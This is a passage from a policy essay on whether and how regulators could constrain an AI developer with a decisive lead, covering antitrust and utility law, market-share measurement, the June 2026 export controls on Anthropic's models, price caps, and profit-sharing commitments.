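Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any level of AI would let the first developer to reach it beat everyone else. Progress may be gradual, so a developer at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on large numbers of important weapons, and a clever design doesn't help much until factories have built it.

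A leader may also struggle to get far ahead of its rivals, because the diminishing returns that help them catch up also slow its own progress. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. But they need access to those outputs, which a company doesn't sell if it keeps its best model for its own research.

A rival state could instead steal the model. On a commonly used five-level security scale, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at levels two to three, while only level five would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority. They don't think a few months would be enough to fix this. Stealing a model's parameters would erase much of a lead in methods, but it would not give the thief any more chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers,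 and might soon fall behind again.

Rivals who could neither copy nor steal the leader's technology might resort to sabotage or missile strikes on its data centres, and nuclear deterrence might still hold. These are serious obstacles to world domination, but they depend on foreign governments being willing to take enormous risks. They offer little help to a domestic regulator that wants to constrain a company before other countries resort to force.

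Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that even a powerful feedback loop might not give a developer a decisive advantage, because the faster AI improves itself, the greater the chance that its developer loses control of it. This is a good reason not to race, but only a weak reason to expect rivals to catch up. If the leader lost control of its systems, its rivals might be no safer.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which teams played governments and technology companies trying to develop transformative AI. Several teams often reached it at the same time, so there was usually more than one winner. Players stole models or research secrets in almost every game, and the losing side often took military action to stop the winner from using its AI. These results come from the game's own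 facilitators and partly reflect its rules, so they are weak evidence about what real companies and governments would do. But they suggest that people who think they are about to lose will act before they know whether the lead is decisive.

### How long would a regulator have?

If the sceptics are right, leads would stay at a few months, each month would bring a modest improvement, and the main problem would be a market lead. A regulator would have years to study prices and contracts and correct its mistakes.

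If the feedback loop starts, the time is much shorter. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. None of these dates is firm, because they depend on recent trends continuing and MacAskill and Moorhouse give the software loop about even odds. But those odds are still too high for a regulator to safely plan on the slower outcome.

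Some of the available time would also pass before the regulator knew what had happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this on 5 November, 113 days later. If capability doubled every eight months, a leader would improve by a factor of about 1.4 over such a delay. At the pace implied by Cotra's estimate, the factor would be between 1.9 and 2.6, and with monthly doubling it would be 13.

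Ordinary procedures would take up more of the time available to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. If a developer's capability doubled every month, it would rise by about 40 per cent in those 15 days.

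## Who could step in, and how fast?

A regulator who noticed a dangerous lead in time would still need the legal power to act. Competition law mostly applies after harm has occurred, one case at a time, while public utility law sets duties in advance. Legislators wrote both for market leads, so both usually start from customers and sales. In June 2026 the US government used a third kind of power, export control, which worked within hours but had few clear rules.

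### Competition law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies since 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to, but simply having a monopoly is legal. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required proof that a firm had monopoly power in a defined market and had wilfully acquired or kept it, rather than growing through a better product, business skill or luck. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court added that merely charging monopoly prices is lawful, because the hope of such profits encourages firms to innovate.

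A developer that pulled ahead through better research would therefore not violate Section 2, however far ahead it got. It might violate Section 2 if it paid cloud companies to refuse to host its rivals' models. The government can sue before the monopoly is complete, but to prove attempted monopolisation it must show anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

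The European Union's equivalent, Article 102 of its main treaty, forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Dominance is easier to prove there than monopoly power is in the United States, because the EU's top court has treated a market share of 50 per cent as evidence of dominance since 1991. Article 102 also covers exploitation, such as unfair prices. But the economist Caffarra (2024) points out in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* that authorities rarely bring exploitation cases, because there is little case law to build on. She expected dominance in AI to be hard to prove for some time. She thought Germany was better placed because its authority can act without proving dominance in a specific market, and that the US Federal Trade Commission was better placed because it can also pursue "unfair methods of competition".

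All these laws already apply to AI developers. Only merger control works in advance, and a company that grows through its own research has no merger to review. Investors can also stay below the threshold for review. Microsoft put $12 billion into OpenAI in three rounds between 2019 and 2023, and Caffarra notes that none required a formal merger filing, because on paper Microsoft did not gain control.

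### Public utility law

The classic US precedent for regulating in advance is *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Nine firms controlled the fourteen grain warehouses in Chicago and set their prices together, so Illinois capped by law what they could charge. The Supreme Court upheld the cap because the warehouses were "affected with a public interest". Illinois did not have to prove that the owners had done anything wrong. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), which concerned the price of milk, the Court dropped the idea that only a special class of businesses could face price controls.

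American legislatures probably have the constitutional power to regulate AI developers as utilities, but they would have to pass a law. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, the Communications Act of 1934 and the Federal Power Act of 1935 each cover particular industries, and AI is not one of them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that judges or agencies could introduce some of the tools of utility regulation under existing law. This seems optimistic, because in January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not use the 1934 Act to regulate broadband providers the way it regulates telephone companies, and AI models resemble telephone service even less than broadband does.

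The EU already has a law of this kind for digital platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It applies to "gatekeepers", which the European Commission designates. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it offers one of ten listed services in at least three member states and meets these conditions:

- it had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year;
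- the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

The list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. The EU adopted it in September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission could perhaps treat a popular chatbot as a search engine or a virtual assistant. EU legislators would probably have to amend the list to cover models that developers sell to other businesses. The Commission can also designate a company before three years have passed if it expects the company's position to become entrenched soon, but the company must still offer a listed service that has users. The invented company Larkfield would have no listed service and no outside users in the version where only its own staff use its model.

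### Measuring market power

Before an authority can show that a firm dominates a market, it has to define the market. The usual test is whether a firm that was the only seller of some group of products could profitably raise the price by about 5 per cent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is wider than that group. The test works badly for a free chatbot, because raising a price of zero by 5 per cent leaves it at zero.

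The next step is usually to calculate market shares. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and 33 per cent was certainly too little. American courts still cite these numbers. Larkfield, with 60 per cent of customer spending on AI, would be a doubtful case even if everyone agreed on how to measure its share.

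Different measures of market share may well disagree. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four: revenue, tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), downloads and web traffic. Thomas finds it difficult to get comparable data for the whole market. The table shows how far apart the four measures could be in an imaginary market with three companies.

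| | Revenue | Tokens | Downloads | Web visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, which sells to businesses | 60% | 30% | 0% | 5% |
| A company with a free chatbot | 30% | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| An open-weight developer | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

Each company leads on at least one measure. Revenue understates the use of cheap and free models. Download counts exclude closed models and don't show how often a downloaded model is used. Web visits exclude use by businesses that connect their own software to a model. Token counts overstate the use of wordy models and of AI agents, which may reread their own work dozens or hundreds of times while completing one task.

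Real data show similar differences. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a platform where customers can switch between models from many developers. Closed models accounted for close to 80 per cent of the tokens but nearly 96 per cent of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan, because they cost about eight times as much per token ($1.86 per million, against $0.23). Which country leads in open models also matters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 on a mix of measures including downloads, though this doesn't show which country leads in closed models.

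Market shares can also go out of date before a case reaches court. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly use of the platform rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion within a year, and that software agents' share of that use rose from 19 to 79 per cent. An authority that calculated market shares at the start of that year would have measured a market made up mostly of people typing, but by the end of the year most use came from agents.

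Economists can instead measure market power from prices with the Lerner index, (P − c)/P, where P is the price and c is the cost of one more unit. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, considers such measures more correct in principle but difficult to apply, because one more unit costs little or nothing and there is no workable way to include the fixed cost of a product still in development. The rough late-2026 figures used earlier for the cost test show that the same company could look like a monopolist or an ordinary successful business, depending on how much fixed cost is counted. A developer with $65 billion in revenue and $32.5 billion in running costs has a margin of 50 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent after $4 billion of fixed costs and 19 per cent after $20 billion.

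Thomas concludes that, where market shares are a poor guide to a firm's power, authorities have to define the market and assess that power in a single analysis of how competition works, and that they need more customer surveys. This is probably better economics, but arguing about effects takes longer than presenting a market share of 90 per cent.

At present, such an analysis would probably not find a monopolist in AI models. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the major AI services kept only 20 to 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. More people switched around major model releases. The OECD counts eight developers that offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier. But Egan and colleagues expect competition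 to restrain prices only if the gap in quality between models does not widen much. A developer that pulled decisively ahead would break that condition, and this evidence of competition would no longer apply.

A prosecutor could define the market narrowly, as the set of tasks that only the leader's model can do. The leader's share would then be 100 per cent, but it would fall sharply if a follower caught up three months later, and judges might reasonably ask why they should spend years on the case.

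### Years for a case, months for a lead

The table compares how long four well-known cases took with a lead of three months, which is about how far the best open-weight model currently lags. Each end date is the date of the first remedy that survived. For the American Microsoft case, that is the 2002 settlement, because an appeals court overturned the 2000 break-up order.

| Case | Start | First lasting remedy | Months | Three-month leads that would fit |
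|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T (US) | November 1974 | January 1984 | 110 | 37 |
| Microsoft (US) | May 1998 | November 2002 | 54 | 18 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | 79 | 26 |
| Google search (US) | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 | 20 |

These numbers leave out some appeals. Google fought the EU's decision until September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began. The American search case against Google started two years before ChatGPT existed, and by the time the judge decided on remedies, he had to consider chatbots as a new kind of competitor. If the US government sued an AI developer this month and the case moved at the same speed, the court would find the company liable in October 2030 and order remedies in November 2031, more than three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

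The comparison is a little unfair to competition law, because a three-month lead can last for many years. If one developer stayed three months ahead until 2031, it might build a large and stable market share, which a slow case could still address. Google's share of search and AT&T's hold on telephones both lasted through their cases. A case comes too late if the lead keeps growing, or if the leader needs only a few months to make it permanent.

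Authorities can sometimes act before they finish an investigation. The European Commission opened a case against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and, 112 days later, ordered it to suspend certain contract terms. It was the first such order in 18 years, and the Commission had to show a likely infringement and a risk of serious, irreparable harm.

Utility rules can be faster, but only once they exist. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, the Commission has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper, and the company then has six months to comply. That is about ten months in total. But the first gatekeepers didn't have to comply until March 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed the law.

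### Should regulators act early?

These delays are a large part of the case for acting early. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that the leading companies use the time to gain political influence, which makes strong rules less likely later. American courts have narrowed many antitrust doctrines over the last forty years, so a case might fail even if the authorities brought it promptly. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that regulation can keep up with AI, despite the usual worry that it changes too quickly, because the supply chain beneath the fast-changing applications is fairly stable. They add that rules guaranteeing fair access to that supply chain would help the many smaller companies that build on it.

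Critics answer that early rules would freeze an industry that is still changing. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, objects to authorities intervening in a young market before they can identify any significant harm to competition. A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, says that a law like the DMA works faster than competition law but becomes outdated quickly, while competition law can adapt. At a 2024 workshop described in the Department of Justice's *Promoting Competition in AI*, the investor David George wanted the market for models to "evolve a little bit" before the government regulated models for safety. He also argued that compliance costs favour large technology companies over start-ups, which his firm invests in. A related danger is that the largest firms would shape the rules.

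The DMA has no category for AI models, which is good evidence for the critics, since legislators spent almost two years on a list that was out of date within eleven weeks. The number of developers at the price-performance frontier also rose from two to eight, which suggests that the market for models is less stable than the markets for chips and cloud computing. Early rules therefore look safer for chips and cloud computing than for models. But the critics prefer a flexible competition law that regulators enforce once harm is visible. That approach depends on having time to correct the harm, and if the harm is a decisive advantage, nobody may still have the power to correct it.

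Caffarra is sceptical of both approaches. She thinks "common carrier" rules, which would require developers to treat all customers alike, are worth considering and could help stop a developer from favouring its own applications. But because rules take so long to write and apply, she finds it unrealistic to expect regulation to disperse the power of companies that already control the money, chips and data.

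### The export controls of June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

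Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass.

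On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, and the department could reimpose the controls if the company did not do so. The episode lasted less than three weeks, whereas the remedy in the Google search case took almost five years.

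The government saved time partly by skipping steps. Officials used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one so broad. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

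It isn't clear that the letter was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had previously said in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the case ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so it did not settle the question. A government may never have to defend its legal theory if its restrictions last only 18 days, as these did.

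The threat also influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in early July. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Think tanks on opposite sides of American politics describe the result as licensing in all but name, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The framework was still secret in October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

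Without published rules, people outside the government can't easily tell a security decision from a political one. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, which in February and March had declared the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying those earlier actions "slim". The export controls may still have had a sound basis, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have imposed them. But it warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Officials with that power could decide who becomes the first mover.

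Most of the critics would accept some fast government power. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Either power would probably be slower to use than a private letter but far quicker than an antitrust case.

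The power to block releases quickly would mainly affect a leader that wants to sell its model. The June letter cut off customers and Anthropic's foreign staff from Fable and Mythos but did not bar the company's American staff from using them. If the government sent the same letter to a developer with a large capability lead, the developer would lose revenue and some of its researchers, but it would keep the model while everyone else lost access.

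## Could regulators cap prices or profits?

Unlike export controls, which can stop a company from selling its model, price regulation lets the company keep selling but limits what it earns. American utility commissions have traditionally set prices to cover a firm's costs plus a fair return on its investment. In the 1980s, British regulators began capping prices and adjusting the cap by a fixed formula. AI companies could also promise in advance to give up very large profits, and OpenAI once did something similar.

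### The revenue formula

Under *cost-of-service regulation*, also called rate-of-return regulation, the regulator works out how much revenue a firm needs in a year and sets prices that should bring it in:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × capital invested)

Operating cost covers the year's running expenses, such as wages, electricity and taxes. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its working life. Capital invested, known as the *rate base*, is the original cost of the equipment minus past depreciation. The allowed return pays lenders and shareholders. In a teaching example from IPU (2017), each group supplies half the capital, and lenders get 8 per cent and shareholders 10 per cent, so the overall return is 9 per cent. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual for American regulators, describes the return as authorised but not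 guaranteed, so a badly run utility can earn less.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, sells 11 quadrillion tokens a year at $5 per million and takes in $55 billion. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Data centres and chips, at original cost | $50bn |
| Past depreciation (two years of a five-year life) | $20bn |
| **Capital invested** | **$30bn** |
| Operating cost | $20bn |
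| This year's depreciation | $10bn |
| Return (10% of $30bn) | $3bn |
| **Allowed revenue** | **$33bn** |

The regulator would cut the price from $5 to $3, but that figure depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. If the chips last three years instead of five, allowed revenue rises to about $38 billion, slightly more than if the regulator had raised the return to 25 per cent. Deciding how to treat research is even harder. If $6 billion of the operating cost pays for work on Larkfield's next model, the regulator could exclude it, which would lower the price to about $2.45, or include it and make today's customers pay for research that extends Larkfield's lead.

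American courts would limit how low the regulator could set the price. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). Hope, a gas company owned by Standard Oil, wanted a return of at least 8 per cent on property it valued at $66 million, based on replacement cost. The Commission valued the property at $33.7 million, based on what Hope had spent less depreciation, and allowed 6.5 per cent. This would cut Hope's yearly income from at least $5.8 million to $2.2 million.

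The Court upheld the cut. It judged the order by its result, whatever method the Commission had used. It said investors should receive a return similar to that on investments with similar risks, and high enough for the company to stay financially sound and attract new capital. The Constitution required no more than that. The Court also recognized that a regulator can't base prices on a company's market value, because that value depends on the prices the regulator allows. If investors valued Larkfield at $1 trillion, the company could not demand a 10 per cent return on that amount.

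This floor would leave a regulator plenty of room to reduce a leader's profits. The main dispute would be over risk. Larkfield's investors could argue that a 10 per cent return on Larkfield would not cover their losses on several other companies that had failed. Hope was an easier case because the company had an established market, and its geologists' estimate of the remaining gas differed from the Commission's by only about 1 per cent. The dispute still took five and a half years from the first complaints to the Supreme Court's decision.

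### A reward for building more data centres

Under rate-of-return regulation, a firm earns its profit on capital, so it has a reason to use too much of it. If the allowed return is *s*, the true cost of capital is *r* and the firm has invested *K*, its owners gain (*s* − *r*) × *K* a year more than they needed to be willing to invest. Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that such a firm will not produce at the lowest cost.

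Suppose Larkfield's true cost of capital is 8 per cent and the regulator allows it a 10 per cent return. To meet growing demand, Larkfield can either build a $10 billion data centre or pay engineers $1 billion a year to make its software more efficient. The data centre would cost customers $3 billion in its first year, made up of $2 billion of depreciation and $1 billion of return. Larkfield still builds it, because it would earn the owners $200 million above their cost of capital that year, while the engineers would earn them nothing extra.

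Power and gas companies do seem to build more when regulators allow them higher returns, but the effect is modest. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) studied four decades of American rate cases and found that regulators had allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points higher than they probably needed. Each extra point was associated with 3 to 4 per cent more capital, or 2 to 4 per cent in the 2026 version of the paper. The excess returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year, mostly through the returns themselves, with relatively little from the extra building.

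In AI, the extra building could matter more than its cost, because surplus data centres give a company more computing power for research, whereas a power company's surplus substations are wasted money. A regulator could therefore lower Larkfield's prices while strengthening its capability lead. Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated firm may expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, and drive out lower-cost competitors.

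The regulator also has to rely on the firm for much of its information. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities delayed rate cases when the existing return favoured them and sought them sooner when it did not. Even regulators with decades of experience overseeing pipes and power lines often rounded returns to whole numbers, though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

An AI company's costs would be much harder to divide up, because it can use the same chips to answer customers, train its next model and run its own research. In the example, depreciation and return together come to $13 billion. If Larkfield says that customers use 80 per cent of its chips when they really use 50 per cent, they overpay by $3.9 billion a year, which funds Larkfield's other work. Demand would also be hard to forecast. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* says rate-of-return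 regulation works tolerably when demand grows slowly and predictably. Use of the OpenRouter platform, by contrast, grew about 46-fold in a year.

### Price caps

A price cap avoids some of these problems because the regulator controls the price and leaves the firm to worry about its costs. The British version came out of the privatisation of British Telecommunications (BT), which had almost no competitors in 1982. Officials wanted to limit its rate of return. Littlechild (1983), in *Regulation of British Telecommunications’ Profitability*, proposed a simpler rule for the services where BT would not soon face competition:

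highest price next year = price this year × (1 + RPI − X)

RPI is inflation as measured by the Retail Price Index, and X is a number fixed in advance for several years. If inflation is 5 per cent and X is 3 per cent, the firm can raise its prices by up to 2 per cent. If it cuts its inflation-adjusted costs faster than X, it keeps the difference until the next review, so it has no reason to build a data centre when hiring engineers would be cheaper.

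The difficulty is choosing X. *How to determine the X in RPI-X regulation* (Bernstein and Sappington, 2000) bases it on how much faster productivity grows, and how much more slowly input prices rise, in the industry than in the economy as a whole. For BT, X was largely the result of bargaining. The Treasury wanted 3 to 5 per cent, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls that he had expected negotiations to last a few weeks, but the government took about 15 months to settle on 3 per cent.

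BT's regulator had room for a fairly large mistake in setting X. With inflation at 5 per cent, a cap with an X of zero would be only about 45 per cent higher after five years than one with an X of 7.5. AI prices move far more. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, an eightfold cut that Goldstein and Salib say took about eight months. With inflation at 3 per cent, a regulator would need an X of about 90 to match that cut even if it took a year.

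Suppose the regulator cautiously chose 50 per cent and Larkfield's costs fell eightfold in the first year. If its price had started at cost, the cap would then be more than four times its costs, and customers would have no real protection. If the regulator chose 90 per cent and costs only halved, Larkfield would have to sell at about a quarter of cost. It could not do that for long, and the *Hope* standard would probably not allow such a cap. The regulator could review X every few months, but it would then be close to regulating costs again. A member of Parliament raised a milder version of this problem in February 1983, when he worried that the formula assumed no significant fall in the cost of BT's equipment (Hansard, 1983).

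Accounting for quality is at least as difficult. A regulator can cap the price of a local telephone call because next year's call will be much the same. If the regulator caps the price of today's AI model, Larkfield can release a better one at any price it likes. If the cap is per token, Larkfield can sell a model that uses more tokens for the same task. Cowan notes in *Price-Cap Regulation* that caps can also encourage firms to save money by reducing quality, so regulators usually add quality controls. Larkfield might use less computing power on each answer, which many customers would find hard to prove.

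Caps are also hard to sustain politically when they work well. Littlechild himself became Britain's electricity regulator and had to reset the caps of 14 distribution companies in 1993–95. He proposed unprecedented price cuts, but the newspapers thought the companies had made excessive profits and that he should have acted sooner. Some called for his resignation, and he eventually reopened the review and tightened the caps. He now thinks he was trying to reward efficiency while the media demanded rate-of-return regulation. An AI leader's profits would probably attract more anger than an electricity company's. If the leader expects the regulator to take its savings away early, it has less reason to cut costs.

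Littlechild originally intended the cap for a firm that would soon have competitors. In 1983, he and the economist Michael Beesley called it "inappropriate if competition is not expected to emerge". He later recommended it for water companies, which had no prospect of competition, because he still preferred it to controlling profits. But *The Regulation of Privatized Monopolies in the United Kingdom* (Beesley and Littlechild, 1989) argued that the case for price caps was weakest for gas and electricity transmission grids and strongest for services such as telecommunications. A company with a decisive advantage would, by definition, have no prospect of competition.

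### Would this damage innovation?

Goldstein and Salib think utility-style regulation would be a disaster for AI. They argue that when the government accepts a single supplier and sets its prices and quality, officials end up deciding which improvements to pursue. They would rather have many companies make large bets, even though most will fail. They also draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that firms innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from success. Roughly four companies at the frontier, with cheaper competitors close behind, may be near the ideal.

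This is a fairly convincing description of the present market. A cap could do harm even if the regulator never protected anyone from competition. If Larkfield charges $5 per million tokens, a follower with costs of $4 can undercut it. If the regulator forces Larkfield down to $3, the follower can't enter, and Larkfield's lead becomes safer. More generally, Evans and Hahn find in *Regulating Dynamic Markets* that neither price caps nor cost-of-service regulation is particularly good for innovation over time, and they prefer careful use of antitrust law.

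But the argument assumes rivalry, which a decisive winner would have ended. If Larkfield is the only company left at the frontier, it alone chooses which bets to make, with or without a regulator. It also faces less competition than the range Aghion and Howitt consider ideal, so it has less reason to improve because nobody threatens its position. A low price can't keep out followers if there are none left. Sitaraman adds that utility rules can encourage innovation among the businesses that depend on a utility, because reliable service at a fair price makes it safer for them to invest. With one supplier left, most of the remaining experiments might come from those customers.

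A cap would still discourage investment in companies that have not won yet. Suppose investors give a start-up a one-in-twenty chance of becoming the sole leader, a position worth $2 trillion. That chance is worth $100 billion to them. If they expect a regulator to limit the position's value to $400 billion, the chance is worth only $20 billion, and they will invest less. Whether that is bad depends on one's view of the race. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to people who would slow AI down for safety, but treat this as a separate matter from market power. The two are hard to separate here, since a cap also gives companies less reason to race for a decisive lead.

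This suggests regulating prices late, and only where competition has clearly failed. McNish takes roughly this view in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*. He would apply cost-of-service rules to particular assets, such as Google's index of the web, not to whole companies. The rules would apply only if the product were much the same whoever made it and the asset had looked like a natural monopoly for long enough. AI models would mostly fail both conditions today. McNish accepts that regulation can delay innovation and won't produce the price that perfect competition would have. But if a regulator waits until it is sure Larkfield has won, Larkfield may already be too powerful to regulate.

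### Promises to give up profits

A company could instead commit to sharing its profits before anyone knows who will win. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding agreement to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. A developer that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing, and may gain goodwill from governments and staff. The proposal measures profit as a share of the world's output, and its sample schedule works like income tax brackets. The table applies this schedule to an imaginary company that earns $2.2 trillion in a world economy of $110 trillion.

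| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share given away | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% (the first $110bn) | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% (the next $990bn) | 1% | $9.9bn |
| 1% to 10% (the remaining $1.1tn) | 20% | $220bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would pay about $230 billion, or a tenth of its profit. Nobody would have to define a market, choose an X or set a token price. Goldstein and Salib also want the gains from AI shared widely, but they see no clear reason why new forms of corporate governance would do this better than regulation and taxation. But a profits tax and the windfall clause both depend on reported profit, which a company can keep low by spending its revenue on more chips and research. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario of a competitive 2045, the four leading companies each earn $100 billion, so they would owe nothing under this schedule, where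 payments start at $672 billion.

OpenAI tried a related idea in 2019, when its nonprofit parent set up a company that could take outside investment but capped what investors could receive. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The cap affected only who would receive the profit, and only if the company was extremely successful. It did not limit OpenAI's prices or total profit. *The Economist* later reported that the limit would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

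OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its new structure. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Sam Altman had said in May that the old structure made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AI companies.

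His reasoning is sound if OpenAI stays one company among many, in which case the nonprofit probably gains. Suppose capped investors could have taken the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value. If the company ends up worth exactly that, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI comes to dominate AI and is worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9 trillion under the old structure and $2.6 trillion under the new one, leaving aside its right to extra shares. The change costs the nonprofit most in the case the caps were meant for. It also shows how weak a voluntary limit can be, because the company and its investors could renegotiate the caps once they had more to lose.

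### Selling AI and using it

All these limits take some of the money a leader makes by selling AI, but they don't reduce the power it gets from its own use of AI. As a closed laboratory, Larkfield would also have no profit to share.

Price regulation could even push a company in that direction. Suppose Larkfield earns $5 an hour when it uses a chip to serve customers, and using the chip for its own research is worth $4 an hour to the company. Larkfield will serve customers. If a regulator cuts the price to $3, Larkfield would gain more by using the chip for research, so customers would get less of the technology and Larkfield's research would speed up. A duty to serve might prevent this, but the regulator would have to know how much computing power Larkfield had and how the company was using it.

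A lower price would also do little to reduce dependence. If a regulator halved the fee for Larkfield's drone software, the two defence ministries would still need three years to replace it.

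## When must a dominant firm share what rivals need?

A price limit doesn't help a company that the leader refuses to supply at all. Mandated access is meant to prevent such refusals by requiring the owner of an essential facility to let others use it. American courts developed this duty for bridges and power lines, then narrowed it so much that it probably wouldn't cover an AI model. The EU recently widened its own version in a case about AI assistants.

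### Bridges, power lines and telephone exchanges

In the early twentieth century, 24 railways met at St. Louis, and their trains had to cross the Mississippi to continue. A group of railways had bought both railway bridges, the main ferry company and the terminals. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court ordered the group's 14 owners to admit any other railway as a co-owner on equal terms, and to offer service on reasonable terms to railways that preferred not to join, rather than simply breaking the group up. The case was partly about competitors combining, so it is a weaker precedent against a company that built its facility alone.

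*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) came closer to that situation. Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When a few towns tried to set up municipal suppliers, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other generators over its lines. A small town could hardly build its own long-distance line, so the refusal could stop it from leaving Otter Tail. The Court ruled against the company four to three.

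The usual test comes from an appeals court's decision in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers' telephones. The court required four things:

1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
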